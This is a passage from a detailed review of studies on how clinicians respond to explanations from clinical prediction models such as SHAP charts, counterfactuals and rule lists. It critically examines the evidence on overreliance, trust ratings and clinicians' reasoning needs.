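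The researchers wrote one case in each set so that CORONET would wrongly recommend discharge. The tool's recommendations are based on the severity of COVID-19 and don't account for emergencies caused by cancer or its treatment. In the first set, Daniel had chemotherapy three days earlier and now had failing kidneys and tumour lysis syndrome, in which dying cancer cells spill their contents into the blood. In the second set, Christine needed admission because of her recent chemotherapy. Of the 23 participants, 15 (65%) chose to discharge Daniel and 11 (48%) chose to discharge Christine. When the tool was right, about 88% of decisions were correct.

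Wysocki and colleagues attribute the mistakes to overreliance, which is probably part of the explanation. But nobody made a decision about Daniel or Christine without the tool, so we can't tell how many participants would have missed the emergencies anyway. Although the researchers argue that all ten cases were about equally difficult, tumour lysis syndrome may be easier to overlook in a written case than a low oxygen level, especially for someone in a hurry. Nine participants finished the whole questionnaire in under 15 minutes and spent less than six minutes on the ten patients.

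The lower figure for Christine doesn't show that the SHAP chart protected her. The difference of four people could easily be due to chance, and she was a different patient with a different reason for admission. Participants also always saw the explained cases second, after they had had some practice.

The SHAP chart was poorly suited to catching these errors because, as with the seizure patient described earlier, the model did not include the deciding fact. More participants said an estimate of uncertainty mattered (22 of 23) than said a list of features did (20). An uncertainty estimate might not have helped Daniel either, because a model can predict mild COVID-19 with little uncertainty. A warning that CORONET does not account for complications of chemotherapy would have been more useful than the chart or the estimate.

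### Signs of confirmation bias

A common worry is that people use an explanation as support when they already agree with the advice, and discount it when they don't. Wysocki and colleagues looked for this pattern in the time participants spent on each patient. The table gives median times.

| What participants saw | Decision matched the tool's | Decision went against the tool's |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 48 seconds | 61 seconds |
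| Score and charts | 38 seconds | 84 seconds |

Decisions that matched the recommendation were faster with the charts than without them (p = 0.04). Decisions against it were slower with the charts, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.17). The researchers suggest that the charts reassured people who already agreed with the tool, which would be confirmation bias. They also suggest that the charts made people who disagreed think longer, which might reduce overreliance.

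The decision times are weak evidence for either effect. Participants did not give an answer before seeing the recommendation, so a doctor who planned to admit Christine but changed her mind because of the tool would count as agreeing with it, just like a doctor who had wanted to discharge Christine from the start. The faster decisions could come from practice with the layout or from boredom, as the paper acknowledges. The slower ones could come from the cases themselves. By the published percentages, Daniel and Christine account for 20 of the roughly 43 decisions that went against the tool, and their notes contained a good reason to hesitate. A proper test would record a first answer, as the heart attack experiment did, and then show explanations for advice that only sometimes agreed with that answer.

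The charts did not change average ratings of trust, satisfaction or understanding significantly, though many individuals changed their answers:

| Rating | Higher with charts | Lower with charts |
|---|---|---|
| Help in making safe decisions | 26% | 26% |
| Reassurance | 22% | 35% |
| Help when unsure how to proceed | 52% | 22% |

The last row comes closest to a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.056). It suggests that an explanation may matter most to people who don't already have a firm view. The first two rows are harder to interpret because some people will change their rating when they answer the same question twice, so a fall in reassurance among a third of participants doesn't prove that the charts unsettled them. The charts also did little to help participants understand when the tool fails. Rated understanding of its wrong recommendations stayed the same for 57% of participants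 and fell for 17%.

### What 86% agreement can show

The highest rate of agreement with wrong predictions comes from ALFABETO, an Italian project whose models predict whether a COVID-19 patient needs hospital or can go home. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked five emergency medicine clinicians and five infectious disease clinicians at a hospital in Pavia to review patients from the hospital's records. Each clinician reviewed ten patients, and two clinicians reviewed each patient, which gave 100 reviews of 50 patients.

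The clinician first saw the patient's age, sex, symptoms, blood results, existing illnesses and X-ray findings. The screen then gave the prediction with three explanations in random order:

- SHAP bars for a boosted-tree model
- a small decision tree that a method called AraucanaXAI had fitted around the same model's prediction
- a Bayesian network, which is a separate model whose diagram of linked probabilities serves as its own explanation

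After all three, the clinician said whether they agreed with the prediction. The researchers chose cases so that half of the predictions were wrong, yet clinicians agreed with 86% of all the predictions on average. Orłowska's 2024 thesis on the same experiment, *A mixed-methods investigation of clinician attitudes towards explainable AI*, gives enough detail to separate agreement with right predictions from agreement with wrong ones.

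| Prediction | Clinician agreed | Clinician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Right (50 reviews) | 47 | 3 |
| Wrong (50 reviews) | 39 | 11 |

The clinicians accepted 94% of correct predictions and 78% of incorrect ones, so they had only a limited ability to tell the two apart. Their answers matched the hospital's record in 58 of the 100 reviews, compared with 50 if they had accepted every prediction.

Bergomi and colleagues link this to the explanations, writing of a "potential over-reliance effect that XAI may promote", and Orłowska thinks explanations most likely increase compliance. The data can't support either statement, because the clinicians saw explanations with every prediction. The invented figures below show four situations that would each produce the observed 78%. The second column is the share of wrong predictions that clinicians would have matched, by chance or judgment, without seeing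 the predictions.

| What happened | No model | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians already held the same view | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| The prediction persuaded them | 50% | 78% | 78% |
| The explanations persuaded them | 50% | 50% | 78% |
| The explanations helped them resist | 50% | 90% | 78% |

The first row is more plausible than it may seem. In this experiment, a "wrong" prediction is one that differs from what the hospital's doctors did during the pandemic. The model learned from such decisions, so its errors are cases in which the doctors departed from their usual pattern, perhaps because of something they saw at the bedside. A clinician who sees only the table given to the model may well make the same decision as the model. One participant said she would have needed to see one of the patients, a 92-year-old with pneumonia. For a borderline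 patient, a decision that differs from the record may not be a mistake.

The 78% limits how much the explanations can have helped. The clinicians rejected only 11 of the 50 wrong predictions, even though they had watched a training video, knew that some predictions were wrong and had three explanations of each prediction. If the explanations had reliably exposed the model's errors, the clinicians would have rejected more of the wrong predictions. The order of the cases may have made the task harder, because every clinician saw five right predictions before the first wrong one. The researchers chose this order so that early mistakes would not prejudice clinicians against the explanations, but it also gave the clinicians time to learn that the system was reliable.

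More experienced clinicians tended to agree more often, which could suggest that experience offers no protection, but with only ten participants the evidence is little more than anecdotal. Participants spent 6 to 85 minutes on the survey, and anyone who reviewed ten patients and thirty explanations in six minutes can't have read them closely.

### The most popular display

In the same experiment, clinicians chose the explanation they found most suitable for each patient. They chose SHAP in 72% of the infectious disease specialists' reviews and 44% of the emergency doctors' (58% overall). The emergency doctors chose AraucanaXAI nearly as often (36%). One of them, who thought aloud during the survey, said that its trees resembled the mental flowcharts emergency doctors use. The Bayesian network was unpopular. The infectious disease specialist who also thought aloud said of it, "I have to take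 a course on this."

Both of these clinicians averaged about 17 seconds per SHAP chart and more than 30 per tree. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that SHAP's simplicity could encourage overreliance and that the extra effort of reading a tree could encourage critical thinking. This is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't test it, because clinicians gave a single verdict after seeing all three displays.

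The emergency doctor said that for one patient SHAP "pushes it more strongly than my evaluation", though it was still his favourite. He found the chart for another patient intuitive but unhelpful, because "it drags everything to one side". He also spent longer on the patient data once the wrong predictions began. Yet he and the other clinician who thought aloud each agreed with nine of their ten predictions, so each accepted at least four of the five wrong ones.

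How highly clinicians rate SHAP may depend on what it is compared with. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) describes an experiment in which 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products before operations. It reports that clinician-friendly explanations scored higher than raw SHAP charts for acceptance, trust and usability.

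### Explanations behind a click

All of these displays put the explanation in front of the clinician. Hospital software may keep it on a separate page, so any effect would depend on whether clinicians open that page.

In *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing*, Bolton, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested this with the decision to switch patients from intravenous to oral antibiotics, which hospitals often make late. Patients with serious infections usually start on intravenous antibiotics and can take tablets once they are stable and a suitable oral drug is available. Switching promptly can shorten the hospital stay and prevent infections from the drip line. In England, 19% of patients stay on intravenous antibiotics even though they meet the criteria for switching, according to *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting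 of patient physiology*.

In the experiment, 42 clinicians from 23 UK hospitals each read 12 vignettes and decided whether the patient should switch. For each vignette, one group had only the standard information, including a national decision aid. The other group also had recommendations from a real machine-learning model and a separate system that followed guidelines. Some of the model's recommendations were wrong.

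The two groups made similar choices for most vignettes, and Bolton and colleagues report that clinicians could identify and ignore incorrect advice. Where the groups differed, clinicians with the tool were less likely to switch, with odds 0.13 times those of the other group (95% interval 0.03 to 0.50). For example, that odds ratio would reduce a switching rate of 67% to about 21%. The clearest difference was in a vignette where both systems advised against switching and the patient's record supported that advice, so the advice improved decisions there by the study's own standard.

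*How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing* (2025), a summary of the study by the research network CAMO-Net, overstates the finding by saying that it challenges concerns about overreliance. With about 21 clinicians in each group, a comparison on one vignette would reliably detect only a shift of roughly 40 percentage points or more, so wrong advice could have misled several clinicians without producing a significant difference. The clinicians also had the decision aid and the guideline system, which may have helped them notice some of the model's errors. Those errors would have been harder to notice with only the model's output.

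Clinicians opened the model's explanations in 9% of the cases where they could. If each clinician had the tool for six of the 12 vignettes, that is about 23 openings out of a possible 252. Just over half of the clinicians opened at least one explanation, so most of those who did apparently opened only one. They may have stopped because reading an explanation took about a quarter of the time spent on the case.

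Clinicians who rejected wrong advice mostly did so without the explanation's help, presumably relying on the patient's data and their own knowledge of infections. The explanations may still have been useful to the few who opened them, since those clinicians may have looked because they were unsure. But a hospital can expect less from an explanation on a separate page, because clinicians may never open it. The blue dots in the heart attack experiment changed people's estimates when they were already on the screen.

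Half of the participants disagreed that the tool had changed their decisions. Many of them may be right, because most choices were the same with and without it. But people are poor judges of such effects, and a small push towards a choice they were already considering would be especially hard to notice.

Whether the tool recommends the more cautious option may matter as much as the explanation. Continuing a drip feels safer than stopping it, and clinicians followed the tool most clearly when it recommended the cautious option. The Pavia clinicians showed a similar tendency. Of their 14 disagreements, 11 were with predictions that the patient could go home, including all three of the correct predictions they rejected. Yet about half of the CORONET participants still sent Christine home. Both of the planned errors in CORONET were recommendations to discharge, so the experiment can't show how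 often participants would have accepted an unnecessary admission.

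## Studies in which clinicians rated explanations

The experiments described so far measured what clinicians did after seeing a model's advice. In other studies, clinicians rate the explanations, usually by agreeing or disagreeing with a list of statements. These self-reports can show which displays people misread or find confusing, but in the sepsis experiments they did not predict behaviour.

### Three explanations of a deterioration alert

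The most detailed comparison is *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026), which tested attribution, counterfactual and rule-based explanations on 39 hospital staff in Wisconsin and Chicago: 21 nurses, 17 physicians (11 of them trainees) and one person who gave no role. Another 23 people started the survey but did not finish it. The survey took 48 minutes on average, so those who completed it may have been unusually interested in explanations.

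The predictions came from a neural network that estimates the chance that a ward patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. The researchers trained it on 284,302 hospital admissions, using 55 features recorded over time. For the survey, they took five high-risk patients from these records and altered some readings to raise the risk further. A physician then confirmed that the cases were realistic and looked high risk.

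For each case, participants learned that the model had flagged the patient, read a table of 13 features, and listed the five that they thought best indicated the danger. They then saw three explanations, one at a time and in random order:

- The attribution explanation charted the patient's readings over time, with red bars for how much each reading had contributed to the risk. The bars came from Integrated Gradients, not SHAP.
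- The counterfactual explanation used similar charts, with dotted lines showing different readings that would have taken the patient out of the highest-risk 5%.
- The rule-based explanation listed conditions, such as a respiratory rate above 20 and a heart rate above 92, that would probably keep the patient in the high-risk group whatever the other readings were.

After each explanation, participants could revise their list of five features. They also rated their agreement with three statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The table gives the averages.

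| Measure | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Number of features ranked differently afterwards | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions did best on every measure, by margins that were small but statistically significant after adjustment for the case, the order and the participant's background. On trust, the adjusted gap was about 0.2 points on a scale with a four-point range, and attributions averaged only about halfway between "neutral" and "agree somewhat".

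At the end, participants rated each type of explanation as a whole. Attributions again had the highest averages, but the difference in trust was no longer significant (p = 0.059), perhaps because each person now gave one rating per type instead of five. The written comments favored attributions more clearly, with 15 of 24 positive, compared with 4 of 23 for counterfactuals and 5 of 25 for rules.

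### What a changed ranking means

The revised lists are the study's only data on participants' actions rather than their opinions. Participants made an average of 0.81 changes per case. If they could change at most five places at a time, the published average and standard deviation imply that more than half of the attribution explanations led to no change. Participants made fewer changes after the first case, and fewer after explanations that came later in the sequence.

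The task probably favoured attributions. Participants had to list the five most important features, and the attribution display showed the five with the largest values, plus any others that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule. It therefore included every feature in the other two displays, and averaged 5.6 features against 3.8 for each of them. A counterfactual shows what changes would alter the prediction, so it gives a reader less reason to reorder a list of important features.

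More importantly, the study had no correct ranking to compare the lists with, so it could not show whether the changes improved them. A nurse who moves oxygen flow to the top because its bar is tall now agrees more closely with the model, which helps only if the model has identified what is wrong with the patient.

Brown and colleagues write that explanations can improve decisions by highlighting important features and acting as a second opinion, but can make decisions worse when the prediction is wrong. Their data can't support either claim, because participants made no treatment decisions. The altered patients also have no real outcomes, so nobody can say which would have deteriorated. Every patient was high risk according to both the model and the physician who checked the cases, so believing the alert was always reasonable. The survey included no false alarm and no low risk score for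 a patient about to deteriorate. An attribution chart for the seizure patient described earlier, with tall bars for lactate and breathing, might have earned the same trust rating as the explanations in the survey.

The survey also had no condition without explanations. Participants had to judge for themselves whether an explanation had raised their trust, and people are often unsure why their opinions have changed.

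### Nurses and physicians

Before and after the five cases, participants rated how important it is for clinical models to come with explanations, again from −2 to +2. Nurses averaged 1.0 both times. The physicians' average rose from 1.50 to 1.89 (p = 0.017). Brown and colleagues suggest that physicians get more use from explanations because they diagnose patients and plan treatment, whereas nurses more often follow protocols that don't change with the explanation.

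This is plausible, but the survey had no question about how participants would use an explanation at work. Profession also had no significant effect on trust, understanding or the number of ranking changes. The results suggest that physicians value explanations more, but not that the two groups need different types. With about 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

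The paper recommends that hospitals offer several types of explanation together, with attributions as the main one. However, only 18 of the 39 participants wanted more than one type. Of those 18, 15 included counterfactuals in their preferred combination and 15 included attributions, although most of the written comments about counterfactuals were negative. Participants agreed much more about length. For attributions, 30 of 39 preferred the top few features to a complete list, and 32 of 38 preferred short rules to full ones.

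### SHAP values over time

Intensive care models often use many hours of readings, which are hard to show in a SHAP chart with one bar per feature. Xian, Mehandjiev and colleagues (2026) looked for a better way to draw these explanations, in a study that HealthManagement.org summarized in *Explainable AI Visualisations for ICU Intubation Risk*. Their model predicts whether a patient will soon need intubation (a tube in the windpipe to support breathing). It uses ten variables over seven hours, so one prediction can have 70 SHAP values, one for each variable in each hour.

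The researchers displayed the values as bars over time, as a heatmap (a grid of coloured cells), and as a force plot, which places the features that raise the risk opposite those that lower it along a single line. They recruited 206 clinicians through Prolific, who answered comprehension questions and rated the displays. The clinicians rated the heatmap highest for usefulness and ease of use, although they found it less clear at first.

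Clinicians may come to prefer a display that initially confuses them, so a hospital that tests several charts for a few minutes each could discard the best one. All three displays showed SHAP values, so a hospital can't use these ratings to judge whether any of them is better than showing the risk alone.

### SHAP charts against a simpler calculation

The QCancer calculator estimates a patient's risk of having cancer. In an earlier experiment with British general practitioners, adding a chart of each feature's weight did not increase their trust in QCancer or their use of its advice, possibly because they had trouble understanding the chart. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) followed this up in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, which compared SHAP charts with a simpler alternative. The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical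 students with an average age of 22, so the results do not come from practising doctors.

The alternative, called Occlusion-1, resets one feature to a healthy value, leaves the others alone, and reports how far the predicted risk falls. In the sepsis example, the predicted risk is 40% with both features, 22% with lactate alone, 16% with respiratory rate alone and 10% with neither. The two methods give these values:

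| Method | Lactate | Respiratory rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 18 points | 12 points | 30 points |
| Occlusion-1 | 24 points | 18 points | 42 points |

Each Occlusion-1 value is easy to put into words. For example, the predicted risk would be 24 points lower if lactate were normal. But the values for the two features add up to 42 points, and the features together raised the risk by only 30. The sum counts the 12 points that come from their combination twice, once for each feature.

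With more features, the values can add up to far more than the predicted risk. One of the invented patients in the experiment is a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, poor appetite and difficulty swallowing, whose predicted risk of cancer of the stomach or gullet is 31.9%. The five features that raise her risk have Occlusion-1 values of 30.8, 28.7, 22.1, 17.7 and 11.3 points, which add up to about 111, so anyone who read them as shares of her risk would be misled.

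Each participant saw four patients, two with a SHAP chart and two with an Occlusion-1 explanation, shown as either a chart or a list of sentences. The risks were QCancer's actual outputs. Participants then rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood each explanation.

| Participants | SHAP chart | Occlusion-1 chart | Occlusion-1 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
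| Medical students | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |

Members of the public found the two charts about equally clear and the text clearer. Rago and colleagues conclude that format often matters more than the underlying calculation. The students' ratings fit that conclusion less well, because students rated the Occlusion-1 chart about as highly as the text. Compared with the SHAP chart, students found only the text significantly easier to understand (p = 0.008) and trusted only the Occlusion-1 chart significantly more (p = 0.035). The researchers did not test a text version of the SHAP values because they could not find a short wording that was both accurate and understandable.

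The experiment also tested whether students understood the explanations. Most could read them at a basic level, with 86% correctly naming the most important feature for at least three of their four patients. But when asked to choose the correct definition of a SHAP percentage from four options, they did so only about 24% of the time, no better than guessing. The figure for Occlusion-1 was about 39%, but the difference between the methods was not significant.

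The test may have been too strict, since one of the "wrong" answers described the percentage as the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature, which is a fair rough summary of SHAP. Even so, the students could find the longest bar in a SHAP chart without knowing what its length measured, and their average rating of 6.18 for understanding the charts seems inconsistent with their answers.

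### A chatbot against a dashboard

Hospitals could also let clinicians ask questions about a prediction. Barbu and colleagues compared a chatbot with a conventional dashboard. Both used the same heart disease model and offered the same SHAP values, counterfactuals and what-if calculations. The chatbot's language model only selected which calculation to run. Fixed templates displayed the results, so the language model couldn't misstate a SHAP value.

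The researchers recruited ten people but discarded five sets of answers that showed signs of dishonest participation, including misuse of AI. Most of the remaining five were students of medicine, public health or physiotherapy, and one was a radiotherapist. They looked up information rather than making decisions about patients, so the study doesn't test reliance. Because the sample is so small, the study is mainly useful for showing what mistakes the participants made.

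For one question, participants had to name the feature that contributed most to a particular patient's prediction. With the chatbot, four of the five participants answered correctly. With the dashboard, all five named the feature with the most influence on predictions across all patients, because the dashboard showed the ranking for all patients next to the ranking for that patient. A doctor who made this mistake could reject a sound prediction or accept a poor one for reasons unrelated to the patient.

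One participant mistook the chatbot for the model that made the predictions. When asked what kind of model it was, they named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model that ran the chat, instead of the decision tree that calculated the risk. Someone who makes this mistake might judge the risk score by their experience with chatbots, which is irrelevant to the decision tree's accuracy.

Participants rated the chatbot higher for ease of use, clarity and understanding, by a median of two points on a five-point scale. The median difference was zero for trust and for willingness to use the system again. The participant with the most clinical experience gave both interfaces identical ratings. All three participants in follow-up interviews wanted a tool that combined the two interfaces.

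Some complaints had little to do with the explanations. A participant who worked in Estonian primary care pointed out that the display gave cholesterol in units doctors there don't use, and that general practitioners would not have one of the model's inputs, a count of heart vessels seen on a scan.

### Three bars and eight clinicians

In *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life*, Antoniadi, Galvin and colleagues (2022) asked the staff of a Dublin clinic to review a tool for patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. The tool estimates the risk that a patient's quality of life is poor. Its model, a set of boosted trees, uses only three features: the patient's age when the disease began, breathlessness when lying flat, and whether the main caregiver had a job before taking on that role. A force plot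 showed each feature's SHAP value.

The researchers invited all 28 members of the clinical team, and eight replied. None had used a decision-support system before. Seven said they would not use one without explanations, and the eighth said they might if it were right 80% of the time. But none agreed that they would use a system that gave explanations and was sometimes wrong (two disagreed and six were neutral).

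The responses to the force plot itself were lukewarm:

| Statement | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The display helps me understand the predictions | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| The explanation adds to my trust | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| The explanation helps me decide what to do | 2 | 5 | 1 |

The last row is unsurprising because the team could not act on two of the three bars. Those bars showed the patient's age at onset and a caregiver's former job, which nobody can change.

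One respondent suggested adding a short explanation of how each feature had affected the result. The researchers did so, replaced the force plot with a bar chart, and concluded that clinicians may not understand SHAP values well enough without an explanation in words. The conclusion is reasonable, since even a chart with three features left some experienced staff unsure. But it rests on a few neutral answers and one suggestion, and the paper does not report showing the new version to clinicians, so it is unclear whether either change helped.

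### Five raters and a nearly circular model

Many papers that introduce a new clinical model end with a short section in which a few doctors rate the model's explanations. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi, 2026) is a recent example. Its model uses records from 233 patients to classify whether a patient's diabetes is in remission after weight-loss surgery. Five clinicians from one institution rated the model's SHAP explanations from 1 to 5 on seven statements.

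The averages ranged from 3.60 to 4.60. The raters agreed least that the summary plot, which shows the SHAP values of all patients at once, was easy to understand without technical training (3.60). The waterfall chart for a single patient scored 3.80. One of the five raters answering one point higher would account for that difference.

Clinicians gave the highest average rating, 4.60, to the statement that the features agreed with established clinical knowledge. This offers little support for the model because it would be hard for these features to disagree. The researchers defined remission as an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) below 6.5% without diabetes drugs, and the model's inputs included the patient's current HbA1c. Algeffari and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and say that this version of the model cannot predict future remission, but the clinicians' ratings do not reflect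 this problem.

The paper's example waterfall chart also contains an odd bar of the kind that explanations are meant to expose. A current HbA1c of 5.5% lowered the patient's predicted chance of remission, although 5.5% is well inside the remission range. The paper describes this value as "persisting hyperglycemia", which shows how easily a reader can make up a medical reason for a bar that doesn't have one.

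The clinicians' criticisms were more informative than their scores. An endocrinologist warned that doctors without training in data science could mistake the size of a SHAP value for the size of a clinical effect. Two clinicians wanted to see trends over several visits instead of single measurements. The researchers reasonably call the exercise preliminary. Readers should be more cautious when a paper presents a similar panel as evidence that clinicians have validated a model.

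### Two reviews of the wider literature

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (2024), screened 778 articles and included ten that measured how explanations affect clinicians' trust. Trust rose in five studies, rose or fell depending on the explanation in two, and did not clearly change in three. The reviewers conclude that a majority of the studies found an increase, but five of ten is half. They rated the risk of bias as moderate or higher in every study.

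Some of the ten studies provide very little evidence. One had only two physicians. Another surveyed 295 physicians about whether explanations would increase their trust, so it measured what physicians expected rather than how explanations affected their trust. Only three studies used tabular data, and one of those did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust.

The other two tabular studies came from one research group and concerned cancer treatment. In the first, some of the 24 physicians and pharmacists skipped the explanations because they seemed redundant, complicated or slow to read, while others misunderstood them or used them to confirm a view they already held. In the second, 41 practitioners found counterfactuals and examples of similar patients easier to understand than other types of explanation. Brown and colleagues found the reverse for counterfactuals,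 perhaps because theirs altered several hours of readings for up to five features at once. Which type clinicians prefer may therefore depend on how complicated the example is. The 41 practitioners were also more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them spot incorrect recommendations.

A broader review by Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, covers 45 studies with at least 30 participants each. That minimum excludes most of the experiments in this report, and the reviewers rejected 222 papers for having too few participants. Of the 45 studies, 29 used images or video, only three included nurses, and only two took place in real clinical settings. Explanations were a factor in 19 of them, with mixed results:

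| Outcome | Better or higher | No effect | Worse or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance (13 studies) | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Trust and similar attitudes (10 studies) | 4 | 3 | 3 |

These counts give small and large studies equal weight, and some of the "no effect" results may come from experiments too small to detect an effect. A fall in trust can also be a good result. In two of the studies where trust fell, the explanations accompanied incorrect advice, so clinicians had good reason to become more doubtful. But in three other studies, incorrect advice was more likely to harm performance when it came with an explanation. Jackson and colleagues recommend that researchers aim for appropriate reliance rather than higher trust in general.

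Two studies in the review compared different ways of explaining individual predictions, and neither found a difference in performance. Clinicians may well prefer attributions to rules, or a heatmap to a force plot, without making better decisions. Only five of the 45 studies measured attitudes, actions and performance together, so researchers can rarely check whether the display clinicians trust most also helps them most.

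## Interviews on clinical reasoning and what clinicians want

Rating scales show which explanation clinicians prefer. Interviews and focus groups can also show where an explanation differs from how clinicians think about a patient. Since 2019, researchers have repeatedly found the same four mismatches. Models use exact values, whereas clinicians think in ranges. Charts show a single moment rather than the trend clinicians follow. Clinicians get a list of features when they are looking for a diagnosis. Staff want to know what to do, but the explanation covers only how the model produced the score.

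Most of these studies had between 10 and 21 participants, often from a single hospital or recruited through the researchers' contacts, and none scored the quality of participants' decisions. They can show that some clinicians have an objection, but not how common it is or whether addressing it would improve care.

### Exact values and guideline ranges

A doctor treating a stroke usually asks whether the patient's blood pressure is above a treatment limit, not whether it is 151 or 154. A tabular clinical model can give different outputs for those two readings, and the SHAP bars then change as well.

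In *From Continuous Predictors to Clinical Thresholds* (Zihni, Cisek and colleagues, 2026), 12 stroke clinicians examined SHAP explanations from real models and altered the inputs to see the effect. The models predicted whether a patient would be living independently 90 days after a stroke caused by a blocked artery. Eight of the 12 said that exact values for blood pressure, cholesterol and blood glucose added needless detail and made the model harder to understand. Small changes to a value moved the SHAP bars in ways they considered clinically meaningless. Six suggested training a second model that used clinical cut-offs, alongside the existing one.

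The researchers then built models of the second kind from the records of 3,017 patients. For patients who had received clot-dissolving drugs, for example, they replaced the systolic pressure with one of three categories, which were up to 110, 110 to 180, and 180 or above. The bars now don't change when the pressure moves within a category, such as from 115 to 175, but a trivial change across a limit, such as from 179 to 181, can have a larger effect than before.

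The table shows how often each model gave a higher risk to a patient who did badly than to one who did well.

| Treatment | Patients | Exact values | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to reopen the artery | 512 | 82.0% | 80.2% |
| Clot-dissolving drugs | 1,981 | 80.7% | 78.5% |
| Mechanical clot removal, with or without drugs | 524 | 81.2% | 79.7% |

All three drops are similar in size, but only the one in the middle row was statistically significant. Zihni and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that categories preserve performance in the other two groups. Those groups had only about a quarter as many patients, so a real loss would have been harder to detect. In the middle group, the share of poor outcomes that the model identified fell from 39% to 32%.

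With the categories, blood glucose also dropped out of the explanations' top features, while diabetes and high blood fats became more prominent. Staff can treat high glucose the same day but can't cure diabetes, so the explanations became less useful for deciding what to do. The paper leaves testing the new explanations with clinicians for a later study.

A less drastic solution is to keep the exact values and print the normal range beside them. Some of the 15 German professionals (12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist) whom Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* suggested this. Each participant saw one real patient's laboratory results and a model's estimate of the risk that the patient's heart failure was about to worsen. The researchers had developed the model from only 173 sets of results and say that it isn't fit for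 clinical use. The estimate came with a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactual explanations and a short rule. Twelve of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first of the three explanations, but five found the chart incomplete in some way.

Printed ranges would also help because the patients used to calculate the reference prediction may be far from healthy. In the linear score described earlier, a patient with a lactate of 3.0 gets a blue bar of −1 point because the intensive care average is 3.5. A lactate of 3.0 is still above the usual upper limit of normal, about 2, but a nurse could easily take the bar to mean that it is fine.

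Clinicians in Pittsburgh who were shown laboratory values as ranges wanted the actual numbers. Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020), in *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, held three focus groups with 21 nurses and physicians who worked in paediatric intensive care. They showed participants five versions of a display with true SHAP values from a real model that estimated a child's risk of dying in hospital. An algorithm had divided the laboratory values into ranges that helped to separate children who died from those who survived. One label read "Cr change from min > 0.35", meaning that creatinine had risen by more than 0.35 from its lowest value. Participants wanted to know the size of the rise, the current value and the lowest value.

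The two groups' complaints are compatible. A guideline limit is meaningful to stroke doctors because it is tied to a treatment, but a cut-off of 0.35 set by an algorithm gives them another number to interpret.

### Snapshots and trends

A SHAP chart explains a single prediction, but several nurses in Pittsburgh said they learned more from a change in risk. A child whose predicted risk has been high for days may worry staff less than one whose risk is lower but has just risen. Participants also wanted the baseline risk shown more prominently, because a risk of 40% is more alarming when the usual risk is 2%.

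The German cardiologists made similar requests. One said that for several laboratory values "the trajectory matters more than a single value". Another said that a risk of 83% meant little on its own, but that a tenfold increase would be a reason to call the patient immediately.

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units in 2024. Ten of the 14 wanted explanations to give them something to act on, such as physiological trends, instead of isolated routine measurements. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, had found the same preference among ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. These clinicians were discussing imaginary tools, including one that warned that a patient's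 heart might stop within minutes.

Showing how every feature's contribution changes over time may not satisfy this request. Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians' needs and developers' goals*, followed the design of a tool at a neurological intensive care unit in Zurich. The tool's model, trained on 143 patients, predicts whether part of the brain will lose its blood supply in the days after an aneurysm bursts. The researchers surveyed 95 clinicians, held a focus group with three clinicians and three developers, and conducted 11 interviews. In seven of these, clinicians thought aloud while using a prototype.

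The prototype showed Shapley values in a bar chart for facts known at admission and in a heatmap for blood tests over time. A senior physician said the bar chart made sense but objected to the heatmap: "I don't need to know all this, I am not a mathematician." The physician wanted to know what staff had done on the day the risk peaked and whether the patient had developed the complication. Clinicians in the intubation study described earlier rated a similar heatmap highly, but they were answering an online survey, while the Zurich clinicians were thinking about patients who can get worse very quickly.

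A simpler chart could explain only the change in risk. Subtracting yesterday's SHAP values from today's gives each feature's share of the rise, as long as both charts start from the same reference prediction. In the sepsis example, today's values are 18 points for lactate and 12 for respiratory rate. If yesterday's were 3 and 2, two bars could show that lactate accounts for 15 points of the 25-point rise and respiratory rate for 10. Barda and colleagues left risk trends out of their final display because they had designed it for single predictions, but they suggested studying trends later.

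### Lists of features and diagnoses

Clinicians tend to look for the condition that would explain a list of abnormal findings. Some of the Pittsburgh participants recognized from a set of SHAP bars that a child's organs were failing. An Australian nurse wanted the software to make this kind of inference itself and warn of possible sepsis "rather than just triggering for a temperature or a heart rate". Staff who are given only a list of features have to work out what to look for and how to treat the patient, which they would know from a diagnosis.

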